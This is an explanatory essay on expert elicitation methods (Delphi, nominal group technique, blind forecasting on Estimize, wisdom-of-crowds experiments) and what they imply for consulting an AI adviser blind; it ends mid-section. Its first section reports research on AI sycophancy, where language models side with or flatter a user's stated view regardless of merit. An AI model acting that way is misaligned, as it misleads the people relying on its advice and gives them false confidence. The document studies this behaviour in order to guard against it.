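# Independent first estimates and anonymity in expert elicitation, and what they suggest for consulting an AI blind

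## Why an adviser's agreement can tell a decision-maker little

Expert elicitation is the practice of collecting judgments from experts by a fixed procedure, usually because data are lacking. As in any meeting, people's answers drift toward what the others in the room think, and especially toward the boss's opinion. Practitioners have developed several remedies since the 1950s. They ask each expert for an independent first estimate, which is a judgment recorded before the expert sees anyone else's. They keep names off the answers and control what the experts learn about each other's views between rounds, and some test the experts on questions with known answers. The same problem arises when people ask an AI system for advice, because it is natural to tell the system what one thinks before asking for its view.

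The principal is the person or body that asks for advice and will make the decision. Suppose a principal plans to move her firm's records to a new supplier. She pastes the plan into a chat window, and the AI replies that the plan is sound. She can't tell from the reply alone how much more confident she should be, because she would also need to know what the AI would have answered if the plan had been bad.

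### What an approval is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In terms of odds it runs:

odds after approval = odds before × (chance of approval if the plan is sound ÷ chance of approval if it is unsound)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the adviser's agreement is no evidence that the principal is right, however well argued it looks. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely when the principal is right than when she is wrong.

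A decision-maker with two advisers starts out thinking a plan is as likely to be sound as unsound. One adviser is selective and endorses 80% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones. The other is agreeable and endorses 95% of sound plans and 85% of unsound ones.

| | Selective adviser | Agreeable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 2.67 | 1.12 |
| Chance the plan is sound after an approval | 73% | 53% |
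| Chance the plan is sound after an objection | 22% | 25% |
| Share of all plans that draw an objection | 45% | 10% |

The agreeable adviser's agreement has moved her estimate by three percentage points. Its objections are nearly as informative as the selective adviser's, so she should take them seriously. But it raises no objection to 85 of every 100 unsound plans.

An adviser that agrees most of the time can still be informative if it endorses sound plans much more often than unsound ones. An adviser that endorsed 95% of sound plans and 5% of unsound ones would be excellent, and it would agree with the principal nearly all the time if her plans were mostly sound. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar pair of rates to study how people use AI advice. It computes a hit rate, the probability that a person accepts correct advice, and a false alarm rate, the probability that the person accepts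 incorrect advice. The same comparison applies when the AI is judging the person's plan.

These terms come from signal detection theory, which also separates leniency from poor discernment. On the theory's usual assumptions (two bell curves of equal width), if the selective adviser only became more lenient, until it approved 95% of sound plans, it would also approve about 61% of unsound ones. The principal's confidence that an approved plan was sound would then be 61% instead of 73%. With the agreeable adviser, it is only 53%, so that adviser must also be worse at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

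### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to side with the user's view or interest regardless of its merits. In the example, sycophancy pushes both endorsement rates toward 100%, and the rate for unsound plans can rise further because it starts lower. The agreeable adviser could be the selective one after learning what the principal hopes to hear.

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. The models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but their tendency to praise what the user prefers was stronger than in the original research. That tendency matters more to someone who presents a plan she obviously likes, because the praise may reflect her preference rather than the plan's merits.

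The cleanest measurement of the effect uses questions with no right answer. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models 20 everyday choices, from cat names to job offers, and asked about both options in each so that a model's own preference would cancel out. When asked neutrally whether one option was the better choice, the models agreed 48% of the time on average. When the user first said they had settled on that option, agreement rose by 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Because the questions had no right answer, the models' knowledge cannot explain the rise. Newer models tended to resist when the user sought agreement by adding "right?", but they went along with the same preference when the user stated it outright. The stakes were low and the models could answer only yes or no, so the 24-point figure should not be applied to a long business plan, but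 the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models from that year on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The community had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. Bayes' rule also requires the rate at which the models clear blameless posters, which the experiment doesn't give. Even if that rate were 100%, the likelihood ratio would be just under 2, so a poster who started at even odds should be at most 66% confident of being blameless after a model cleared them. Reddit votes are fallible, and newer models have replaced those eleven.

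*FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic by default. A system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made cold replies more common.

Some movement toward the user is reasonable, because a competent person's opinion is evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell and Heydari, 2025) therefore measures how far a model departs from the update that Bayes' rule would give from the model's own starting beliefs, which separates people-pleasing from sensible revision. But even sensible revision can make an adviser's agreement uninformative to the principal. An unfavourable reading by the selective adviser counts 3.5 to 1 against a plan, because it occurs with 70% of unsound plans and 20% of sound ones. If the adviser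 treats the principal's backing as evidence of 4 to 1 in favour, that backing outweighs even an unfavourable reading, and the adviser will endorse every plan she brings. She then learns nothing from its approval, even though it isn't flattering her, because her own opinion determined the answer.

### Yes-men, human and artificial

Economists described the human version of this problem long before chatbots. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates them subjectively, and that this incentive arises from the firm's need to make them work hard. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism with a boss who needs an estimate of some number. The boss already has a rough estimate, and an employee can get a better one by working at it. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss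 can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate, so the employee benefits from guessing what it is. *Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting* finds a related problem in firms where a superior cannot judge an idea separately from the person who assessed it. The subordinate ignores his own information and tries to confirm what the superior already believed.

AI training may partly reproduce this, with human raters in the role of the boss. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not take their side, and developers train models on such ratings. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked three small open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before training on human preferences began. Earlier training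 on example conversations had brought it to at least 92% of the level measured after the preference stage. After all training, the three models sided with the user's stated opinion more than 90% of the time. Whether the large commercial models became sycophantic in the same way is an open question, since their developers do not publish the intermediate versions.

### Why discounting is not enough

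A principal who knows that her adviser is agreeable can discount its approval. The 53% in the worked example already includes this discount, since it is the correct answer for someone who knows both rates. Discounting protects her from false confidence, but it doesn't help her judge whether the plan is any good.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates an ideally rational user discussing a yes-or-no question with a chatbot. In every round, the user gives an opinion and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence, chosen either at random or to support that opinion. When the chatbot always chose supporting evidence and could invent it, unsuspecting users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer in half of the simulated conversations. Users who allowed for sycophancy did much better. With a very sycophantic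 chatbot, they learned almost nothing and mostly stayed near the 50% confidence they started with. A chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% to 50% of its replies misled these users more, because it was informative enough to be worth believing but still led them to false certainty more often than an impartial chatbot did.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a similar result. If a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user has just stated, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world, then a population of such users gets no closer to the truth on average, while each user grows more certain. The paper also reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even, with an AI supplying further sequences over three rounds. With an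 ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule. When the AI chose sequences to contradict the person's guess, 14.1% did, and when the sequences came from a list fixed beforehand, 29.5% did. Evidence chosen without regard to the guess therefore did better than evidence chosen to contradict it, though more people dropped out of the fixed-list group, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

An adviser who tends to agree can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on a range of economic and social decisions, then let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic and gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from their leanings, and it made them modestly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers asked for predictions,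 82% had expected the opposite effect on people's leanings. The chatbot probably had this effect because its replies contained facts and counterarguments that people had not thought of. The arithmetic above therefore applies to the adviser's verdict, but a principal can still learn a good deal from the reasons given with it.

### Hiding the view and hiding its owner

To make the verdict itself informative, the decision-maker has to change what the adviser knows before it answers. She can hide two things, which are easy to confuse because people call both "blind".

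A decision-maker can keep her opinion from the adviser, for example by listing three suppliers and asking which is best without hinting at her favourite. The adviser then answers independently, so if the two agree, her opinion did not cause the agreement. She can also share the opinion anonymously, for example by writing "a colleague suggests this supplier". Anonymity gives the adviser less reason to please anyone or defer to rank, but the opinion can still influence the answer.

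The main traditions of expert elicitation combine independent first estimates and anonymity in different ways. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the early 1950s, puts questions to experts in rounds. Khodyakov, in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, lists its four defining features as anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to the participants and a statistical summary of the group's answer. Participants answer the first round without seeing one another's views, then see those views in later rounds without names attached. In the nominal group technique, people meet but write down their ideas in silence before anyone speaks, and they vote privately at the end.

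In the best-known form of structured expert judgment, the organisers also test the experts with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Wisdom-of-crowds research studies when the average of many people's estimates is more accurate than most of the individual ones. This depends largely on whether their mistakes are independent enough to cancel out.

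A decision-maker can ask an AI the same question before and after telling it her position, and record both answers. Her opinion cannot have influenced the first, blind answer. She still needs to know how often the AI's blind answers are right, because hiding which supplier she prefers will not help an AI that cannot tell a good supplier from a bad one.

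## How the Delphi method and the nominal group technique collect judgments

In the Delphi method and the nominal group technique, people first answer privately, then can revise their answers after learning what others think. Researchers therefore have at least two answers from each participant and can check whether the later ones are better than the first.

### Delphi at RAND

The RAND Corporation, which did much of its research for the US Air Force, looked from its early days for better ways to use the knowledge of a group of experts. Its researchers first worked on the statistics of combining separate opinions. In 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds of questions, with a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The procedures that grew out of this became known as Delphi.

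Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, gave three reasons for avoiding an ordinary committee. The member who talks most has a large influence on the outcome, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves the members' interests rather than helping to solve the problem. Members also feel pressure to conform.

He listed three features meant to counter these faults. Anonymity means that people answer a written questionnaire and nobody learns who gave which answer, so a forceful member has less influence over the rest. Controlled feedback means that a facilitator summarises the answers between rounds, which keeps out irrelevant talk. Statistical group response means that the organisers calculate the group's answer, usually as the median (the middle answer when all are put in order), so the exercise can end while people still disagree.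 Khodyakov's list has four features because it counts the repeated rounds separately.

*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes a typical exercise, in which participants communicate only through a facilitator. Suppose the facilitator asks seven engineers when a new kind of battery will be on general sale, and they answer 2028, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2040 and 2055. The facilitator sends everyone the median, 2033, and the quartiles, 2030 and 2040, which mark off roughly the middle half of the answers. The engineers may then revise their estimates, and anyone still well outside the middle range has to give reasons. The facilitator circulates a summary of these reasons and asks for counterarguments. After circulating the counterarguments, the facilitator collects new estimates, and the median of this last set is the group's answer.

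Health researchers now often use Delphi to draw up guidelines. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes a version in which people rate statements, often on a scale from 1 to 9, and add comments. In the second round, each person sees their own earlier rating beside the panel's median, along with a selection of the comments, and rates the statements again. Most studies stop after two rounds because participants drop out. The organisers decide beforehand what will count as consensus, for example a median of at least 7 without too many ratings at the low end of the scale. This rule measures how much the panel agrees, but the organisers usually have no way to check whether the panel is right.

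### The nominal group technique

Delbecq and Van de Ven designed the nominal group technique for people who can meet in one room. McMillan and colleagues describe four stages. First, the facilitator asks a question, and the participants spend up to twenty minutes thinking and writing in silence. Then they take turns stating one idea each, and the facilitator writes every idea on a board, word for word and without discussion, until nobody has any more. In the third stage, the group talks through the list to make sure everyone understands it, and may merge similar ideas. Finally, each person privately scores a few favourites, commonly giving five points to the best of five, and the facilitator adds up the points.

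Everyone in the room knows who proposed what, but the ballots are confidential. The ideas are fully independent only while people are writing in silence. Boje and Murnighan (1978) note in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* that once the turns begin, participants may add new ideas that build on what they have just heard. According to the same paper, the original design also let the group alternate between votes and short discussions until one option was clearly ahead.

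Points and ballots suit a question like "What should the clinic do first?" When the answer is a number, researchers use a simpler form called estimate-talk-estimate. Each person writes down an estimate, the group discusses the question, and each person privately writes a second estimate. The organisers then take the mean or median of the second estimates.

A current version is the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used it with five groups of five people, who judged whether 25 published findings in social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. For each finding, participants had about fifteen minutes to read the claim alone and enter a probability, with a lower and an upper bound and their reasons.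 They then saw the group's estimates and reasons without names, talked face to face for about fifteen more minutes, and privately entered a final estimate. This procedure kept Delphi's anonymous first answers but added a discussion in person, where participants could choose to say which estimate was theirs and defend it.

### Dalkey's experiments

Dalkey's main evidence comes from experiments that RAND ran in 1968 and published in 1969. Most participants were UCLA students, and the questions were about the sort of facts found in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to guess, and two answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The memorandum's summary gives totals of ten experiments and about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, but its body gives 11 experiments and close to 5,000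 answers per round to some 300 questions. This account uses the body's figures.

To compare Delphi with discussion, Dalkey divided ten graduate students into two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by questionnaire, over four rounds, and ten in a meeting. In the meetings, which were better organised than most, the group chose a leader at random, listed everything it knew that bore on the question, worked out several ways of reaching an answer and then tried to agree on one. The questionnaire groups were closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions and the meetings on 7. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the result proves little by itself. In an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, Dalkey wrote that he and his colleagues had presumed the meetings would do better, because people can tell each other more face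 to face.

Dalkey gave it more weight because other experiments had similar results. Robert Campbell had asked graduate students to forecast 16 economic indices. Those using Delphi were more accurate than those using whatever method they liked on 13 indices and less accurate on 2. When Campbell then had the Delphi groups discuss a few of the indices in person, most of their answers got worse. The groups that had been free to talk all along mostly improved, so discussion may have helped people who had not yet pooled what they knew and harmed those who had.

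A larger set of results compares the group's median before and after feedback. Between the first and second rounds, the median moved closer to the truth on 89 of 220 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. It improved in 64% of the cases where it moved, which is very unlikely to be luck. In each of the 11 groups, it improved at least as often as it got worse. But the gains were small, and Dalkey himself called the improvement "not particularly impressive".

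Dalkey also checked whether people would have improved just by thinking again. One group answered the same 20 questions a day later without feedback, and its median improved on 9 and worsened on 9. A comparison group that got feedback improved on 8 and worsened on 5. Another group, asked again after half an hour without feedback, improved on 4 and worsened on 7. Dalkey concluded that the feedback caused the improvement. But the differences are small for sets of 20 questions, and in an older RAND study that he had described in 1967, 11 people who only reconsidered their answers ended up as accurate as 23 who had seen the group's answers.

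Almanac questions are a convenient substitute for the questions people take to experts, which are often about the future. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, therefore ran two-round Delphis on short-range predictions with eight groups of about 20 people. The method worked at least as well as it had on almanac questions. All these tests concern matters of fact. Dalkey discussed value judgments separately and had not yet tested Delphi on them.

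### How people revised their answers

Dalkey explained the improvement by dividing participants into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers were more accurate on average. If the swingers move toward the group's average, that average moves toward the holdouts, and so usually toward the truth. Suppose the true value is 100, the holdouts average 90, and an equal number of swingers average 50, so the group's average is 70. If the swingers all move to 70, the group's average rises to 80, although nobody has learned anything new about the subject.

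The median is harder to shift because it changes only if somebody crosses it. If all seven engineers in the battery example moved to 2033, they would agree perfectly, but the median would still be 2033 and no more accurate. Dalkey's simple account also left part of the improvement unexplained. The whole group was more accurate than its holdouts in 94 cases in the first round and in 125 in the second, and movement toward the average alone can't produce that change. He suspected that seeing the summary prompted people to use knowledge that their first answers had left out.

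He compared the process to two forces acting on each person, one pulling toward the median and the other toward the truth. People changed their answers more when they were further from the median or further from the truth. The pull of the median was much stronger, which is unsurprising because the questionnaire showed people the median but not the true answer.

In the first round, the group's average error rose in proportion to the spread of its answers, so a wide spread was a reasonable sign that the group might be far off. Feedback then reduced the spread more than it reduced the error. For an equally narrow spread, groups were therefore less accurate, on average, in the second round than in the first. Most of the narrowing happens between the first two rounds, as Dalkey (1968) had already reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction*. Anyone deciding how far to trust a Delphi panel should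 therefore ask to see the spread of its first answers. Dalkey considered telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, so that they would have a reason to think again but no median to aim for.

The participants' ratings of their own competence showed which questions were hard much better than they showed which participants were accurate. Dalkey hoped that the people who rated themselves highest would form a more accurate subgroup, but in these experiments they never did. But the group's error on a question tended to be smaller when its average self-rating on that question was higher.

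Dalkey found no measurable gain from sharing reasons as well as numbers. He asked people whose second answers fell outside the middle range to explain themselves, and showed the group a summary before the third round, while a control group saw only medians and quartiles. In the comparison with the meetings, where reasons also circulated, the questionnaire groups were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. They may have been tired, since they worked through a whole set of questions in one afternoon, or they may have had nothing useful left to add.

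The students all drew on much the same general knowledge, and the reasons were further opinions. Dalkey left open whether new facts would help more. They probably did in Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot experiment.

### Less favourable results

Gustafson, Shukla, Delbecq and Walster published a much less encouraging test of Delphi in 1973. They gave people a height or a weight and asked how likely it was that someone of that size was a man or a woman. According to Boje and Murnighan's summary, Delphi did no better than open discussion or people working separately, and estimates were no better after feedback and sometimes worse. Groups that used the nominal technique, which one of the four researchers had helped to design, were more accurate than the Delphi groups. These groups used the technique's estimate-talk-estimate form.

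Boje and Murnighan then ran their own comparison with 324 students, who answered two questions like Gustafson's and two almanac questions three times each. Some students were in Delphi groups, some were in nominal groups, and some worked alone and only reconsidered their answers. One question asked for the diameter of Jupiter, which is about 87,000 miles. The Delphi groups started close, with an average of 96,000, but moved to 156,000 and then 173,000 as they read each other's answers and reasons. Their confidence, averaged over all four questions, rose in every round. Averaging the answers of the students who worked alone gave results at least as good as those of either technique.

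The nominal groups were the least accurate of the three, although participants liked that technique best. Discussion can't fully explain the inaccuracy, because the nominal groups' average first estimates, made before anyone spoke, were further off than the Delphi groups' on all four questions, though only slightly on one. Boje and Murnighan also used the mean as the group's answer, and a few extreme guesses can shift a mean much more than a median. The drift on the Jupiter question is still a useful warning, because the Delphi groups had no dominant speaker to mislead them.

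Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the evidence available at the time in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi did better than a simple statistical combination of people's separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and about equally well in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured procedures.

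Such a tally shows the direction of the evidence, but it counts a tiny difference as much as a large one. It also depends on which studies are included. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, left out two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, and Delphi's lead over discussion shrank from five against one to three against one. Rowe and Wright themselves cautioned that laboratory Delphis differ from the original idea, especially in how much the participants know and what feedback they get, and thought that a properly run Delphi might do better.

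Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events. After answering each one, participants saw between 6 and 18 other answers with written reasons, and two thirds of those answers always contradicted their own. Even in the groups that changed most, people revised only a little over one answer in ten, and the changes for the worse roughly cancelled out the changes for the better. Because the majority disagreed with every participant, right or wrong, its size gave no indication of which answer was correct. Only the written reasons could have helped, and they did not, much as in Dalkey's test fifty years earlier. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary Delphi, where the balance of opinion is real and may be worth following.

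### How much comes from averaging and how much from later rounds

Combining answers helps partly because of arithmetic. If the truth lies above the median, everyone at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and the reverse holds if the truth lies below. The median is therefore at least as accurate as half of the group. The error of the mean cannot exceed the average error of the individuals, because guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low. If everyone errs in the same direction, nothing cancels and the error of the mean equals the average individual error. In Dalkey's data the benefit was large, and the error of the median was still falling at 29 people, the largest group he examined.

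Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment makes it possible to separate this benefit from that of the later rounds. They assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, which estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000. Each group used open discussion, the nominal group technique (estimate-talk-estimate), a two-round Delphi or a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay according to the correct answer, and the final price serves as the group's estimate. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for the nominal groups, 7.1 for the markets and 7.2 for open discussion. These differences were not statistically significant overall, and with only 11 groups per method they could easily be due to chance.

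For three of the methods, Graefe and Armstrong also had the private estimates people made before any contact with the group. They compared the final result with these individual estimates, then with the simple average of each group's private estimates.

| | Delphi | Nominal groups | Prediction markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error compared with individuals (points) | 3.60 | 3.10 | 3.05 |
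| Reduction in error compared with the group's average first estimate (points) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Approximate share of the gain due to averaging alone | 85% | 87% | 94% |

Averaging the private first estimates, without a second round, would have produced about six sevenths of Delphi's gain. Only Delphi's extra half point was statistically significant, and it may overstate the benefit of the second round because Graefe and Armstrong used the mean for the first estimates and the median for the final ones.

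If we add the later gains back to the final errors, the plain averages of the Delphi and nominal groups were off by roughly 6.2 and 6.3 points, compared with 7.2 for the groups that simply talked. Dalkey had said much the same of his meetings in 1967. If the participants had started with anonymous guesses, he said, the median guess would have been more accurate than the consensus they reached after a thorough discussion. Fischer (1981), in *When oracles fail*, compared averaging, discussion, Delphi and estimate-talk-estimate on probability forecasts, and found that combining several experts' opinions helped substantially but found no evidence that the method of combining them mattered much.

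The students in these experiments had little information to share and no boss in the room. Later rounds could add more when experts each know different things. A meeting where some members outrank others could also do more harm, as Graefe and Armstrong expected.

The best recent evidence in favour of discussion comes from *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), in which 500 people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then discussed half of the questions in online chats, in groups of four. On a standardised scale, the average of a group's first estimates had an error of 1.18, and the answer the group agreed on had an error of 0.72. That is a far bigger gain than Dalkey or Graefe and Armstrong found from a second round. Part of the gain may come from using the mean as the benchmark,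 since absurd guesses distort a mean but a group can discard them during discussion.

The content of the discussion also mattered. Groups that broke the problem into parts, for example by estimating a tower's height from its likely number of storeys, tended to do better than groups that mostly compared their numbers, although they had started out no more accurate. In a second experiment with 240 people, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told some groups to break the problem down and others to combine their initial guesses, and the groups that were told to break it down did better. The usual Delphi feedback of medians and quartiles lets people compare numbers but doesn't help them break the problem down, which may be one reason its later rounds add so little.

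On the kinds of factual questions researchers have mostly used, private first estimates and averaging account for most of the improvement over a single person, and later rounds account for perhaps a seventh at most. Later rounds help more when people use them to work out a new answer together. Averaging requires several advisers whose mistakes differ. A principal who consults only one adviser has nothing to average, but she can still borrow the practice of recording the adviser's answer before the adviser hears hers.

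## When seeing other people's answers makes a group less accurate

When people see one another's estimates, most move toward the middle of the group, and their individual estimates usually become more accurate. But the group as a whole may not become more accurate, and the person who consults it may end up worse informed.

### How everyone can improve while the average stays the same

Suppose three people estimate the cost of a project whose true cost is 100 (in thousands of dollars). They answer 80, 90 and 140, which average 103.3. The diversity prediction theorem, which Scott Page set out in his 2007 book *The Difference*, relates the error of this average to the errors of the three people:

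squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and it measures how much people disagree. Here the individuals' squared errors average 700 and the variance is 689, which leaves 11 for the squared error of the average. This works because each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the error of that average. When we square this sum and average it over the group, the cross term vanishes because differences from an average add up to zero.

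Now let everyone see the average and move part of the way toward it.

| | First estimates | Everyone moves halfway | Everyone moves nine tenths of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80, 90, 140 | 92, 97, 122 | 101, 102, 107 |
| Average squared individual error | 700 | 183 | 18 |
| Variance | 689 | 172 | 7 |
| Squared error of the average | 11 | 11 | 11 |

When all three people move halfway, each gets closer to the truth, but the average doesn't change. Their disagreement falls by exactly as much as their individual error.

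The theorem holds for any set of numbers, and it doesn't imply that disagreement is good in itself. If a fourth person joins the first three and guesses 200, the variance more than triples, but the squared error of the average rises from 11 to 756 because the new guess is so far off. The theorem does show that we can't judge a group's answer from its members' accuracy alone, and that convergence by itself doesn't change the average. Influence makes the average worse only when it gives some people's errors more weight than they had before.

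### The Zurich experiment

The best-known experiment is by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They seated 144 students at ETH Zurich in separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, students saw none of the others' answers on two questions, the average of the group's previous answers on another two, and every individual answer on the remaining two. They earned money for each estimate within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, so their only reason to agree with others was to be more accurate.

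A few students guessed far too high, which made the ordinary average nearly useless. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the average first guess was 2,644. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of huge guesses by averaging on a logarithmic scale, was much closer, at 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithms of the guesses.

They named three effects. In the "social influence effect", the estimates converged strongly without making the group significantly more accurate. In the "range reduction effect", the truth ended up farther from the centre of the estimates and closer to the edge. To measure this, they sorted each group's 12 estimates. A group scored 6 if the truth lay between the two middle estimates, less the further out it lay, and 0 if it lay outside all of them. The score was about one point lower when students had information about the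 others' estimates. In the "confidence effect", this information also made students more certain of their answers than those without it.

The range reduction effect matters most to a principal, because she sees only the answers. Suppose the principal in the cost example has a budget of 100. If her three advisers tell her 80, 90 and 140, she can see that they don't know, and she will probably investigate further. If they have talked beforehand and tell her 101, 102 and 107, she will conclude that the project costs slightly more than she has, and may cancel a project she could have afforded. The average is the same in both cases, but the second set of answers looks precise, and she can't tell from it how far apart the advisers were at first. Dalkey had seen something similar in his Delphi groups, where feedback reduced the spread of answers more than it reduced the error.

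The groups' error in the Zurich experiment fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, although the paper's title suggests that the groups became less accurate. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) mistakenly report in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* that the error rose. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the small improvement to coincidence. The typical student guessed too low, while the ordinary average, inflated by a few enormous guesses, was too high, so seeing it pulled students upward, toward the truth. The experiment therefore shows that influence made the spread of answers and the students' confidence less trustworthy, but not that it made the group's central answer worse.

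Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that the students' individual estimates improved when they exchanged information. He also suggested that they earned more and that their confidence rose along with this success. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted that individuals had improved. They noted that, under the diversity prediction theorem, individual error must fall when people's estimates converge and the group's error stays constant. They added that the students stated their confidence before learning their earnings, so success could not have reassured them. In their view, the danger arises precisely because people use others' answers to improve their own.

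Both sides are right about the data, and they disagree mainly about whether individual or group accuracy matters. Someone who will ask one member of the group and act on the reply is better off if that member has seen the others' answers, but this may not be true for someone who collects all the answers and treats their average and spread as evidence.

### Blind forecasts on Estimize

Few of the students in Zurich knew anything special about Swiss crime, so they had little knowledge to lose. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people who might have more to lose, the users of Estimize, a website for forecasting companies' quarterly earnings per share. About a third of the users in the study were financial professionals, and the others included students and people working in the industries concerned. The site averages their forecasts into a consensus. Before forecasting,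 users could open a page showing the current consensus and everyone else's forecasts, and the site recorded who did.

Da and Huang first analysed 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. Individual forecasts were somewhat more accurate when the user had looked at the page. But when Da and Huang calculated a separate consensus for each group on each announcement, the consensus of users who hadn't looked was closer to the truth 59% of the time. They then split the error of each consensus into average individual error and diversity, as in the diversity prediction theorem. The forecasts made after looking had the lower average individual error in 54% of cases but were more diverse in only 41%, and the loss of diversity outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

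They also estimated how much weight users gave to their own information. Users who had not looked at the consensus gave it more weight than was best for their own accuracy. Looking brought the weight closer to the ideal, which explains why individuals improved. But it also made each user's private information count for less in the consensus. Some overconfidence in individual forecasters can therefore be useful to the group.

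A weakness of these comparisons is that users chose whether to look, and perhaps they looked when they knew little. Da and Huang therefore persuaded Estimize to run an experiment in 2015 that hid other users' forecasts from randomly selected users on randomly selected stocks. These users could still see the company's past earnings and the consensus of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest one in time by a user who could open the full page.

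Individual forecasts were again slightly more accurate when users could see the others' numbers, by about a fifth of a cent per share, but the consensus of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of 103 announcements. A fair coin would give at least 62 heads in 103 tosses about one time in forty, so this is good evidence, though less conclusive than Da and Huang's result, for which they report a far smaller probability.

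In a pilot covering 13 stocks, the site revealed the other forecasts as soon as a user submitted a blind one, so Da and Huang could also compare each user's blind forecast with the same user's revised one. The blind consensus was more accurate for ten stocks and less accurate for two, with one tie. Da and Huang found these results compelling, but most of the margins were tiny. For Apple, the blind consensus missed by 7.44 cents and the revised one by 7.45. For Gilead, a drug company, the revised consensus was better by almost three cents. Although the blind consensus was more accurate for most stocks, its total error across all 13 was practically the same as that of the revised consensus.

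Because of the experiment's results, Estimize began in November 2015 to hide other people's forecasts from every user until they had made their own. Its consensus beat the Wall Street consensus 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time, on the same stocks, after the change. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on the site or on Wall Street could explain the increase. Da and Huang still found an increase when they compared announcements with similar numbers of forecasts, though it was smaller and could have been chance where there were more than 30 forecasts.

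### Two advisers

Most principals have far fewer than 30 advisers, and with only two the effect of influence is easy to calculate. Suppose each adviser's estimates have a typical error of 10 (a standard deviation of 10 around the truth). The error of their average depends on both errors and on the correlation between them, which is 0 if the advisers err independently and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together:

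error of the average = ½ × √(first error² + second error² + 2 × correlation × first error × second error)

If the advisers answer independently, their average has an error of 7.1. If the second adviser sees the first one's answer, the second adviser's error falls from 10 to 9, but the correlation between the two advisers' errors rises to 0.8.

| | Both answer independently | Second adviser sees the first answer |
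|---|---|---|
| Error of the first adviser | 10 | 10 |
| Error of the second adviser | 10 | 9 |
| Correlation between their errors | 0 | 0.8 |
| Error of the average | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Typical gap between their answers | 14.1 | 6.1 |

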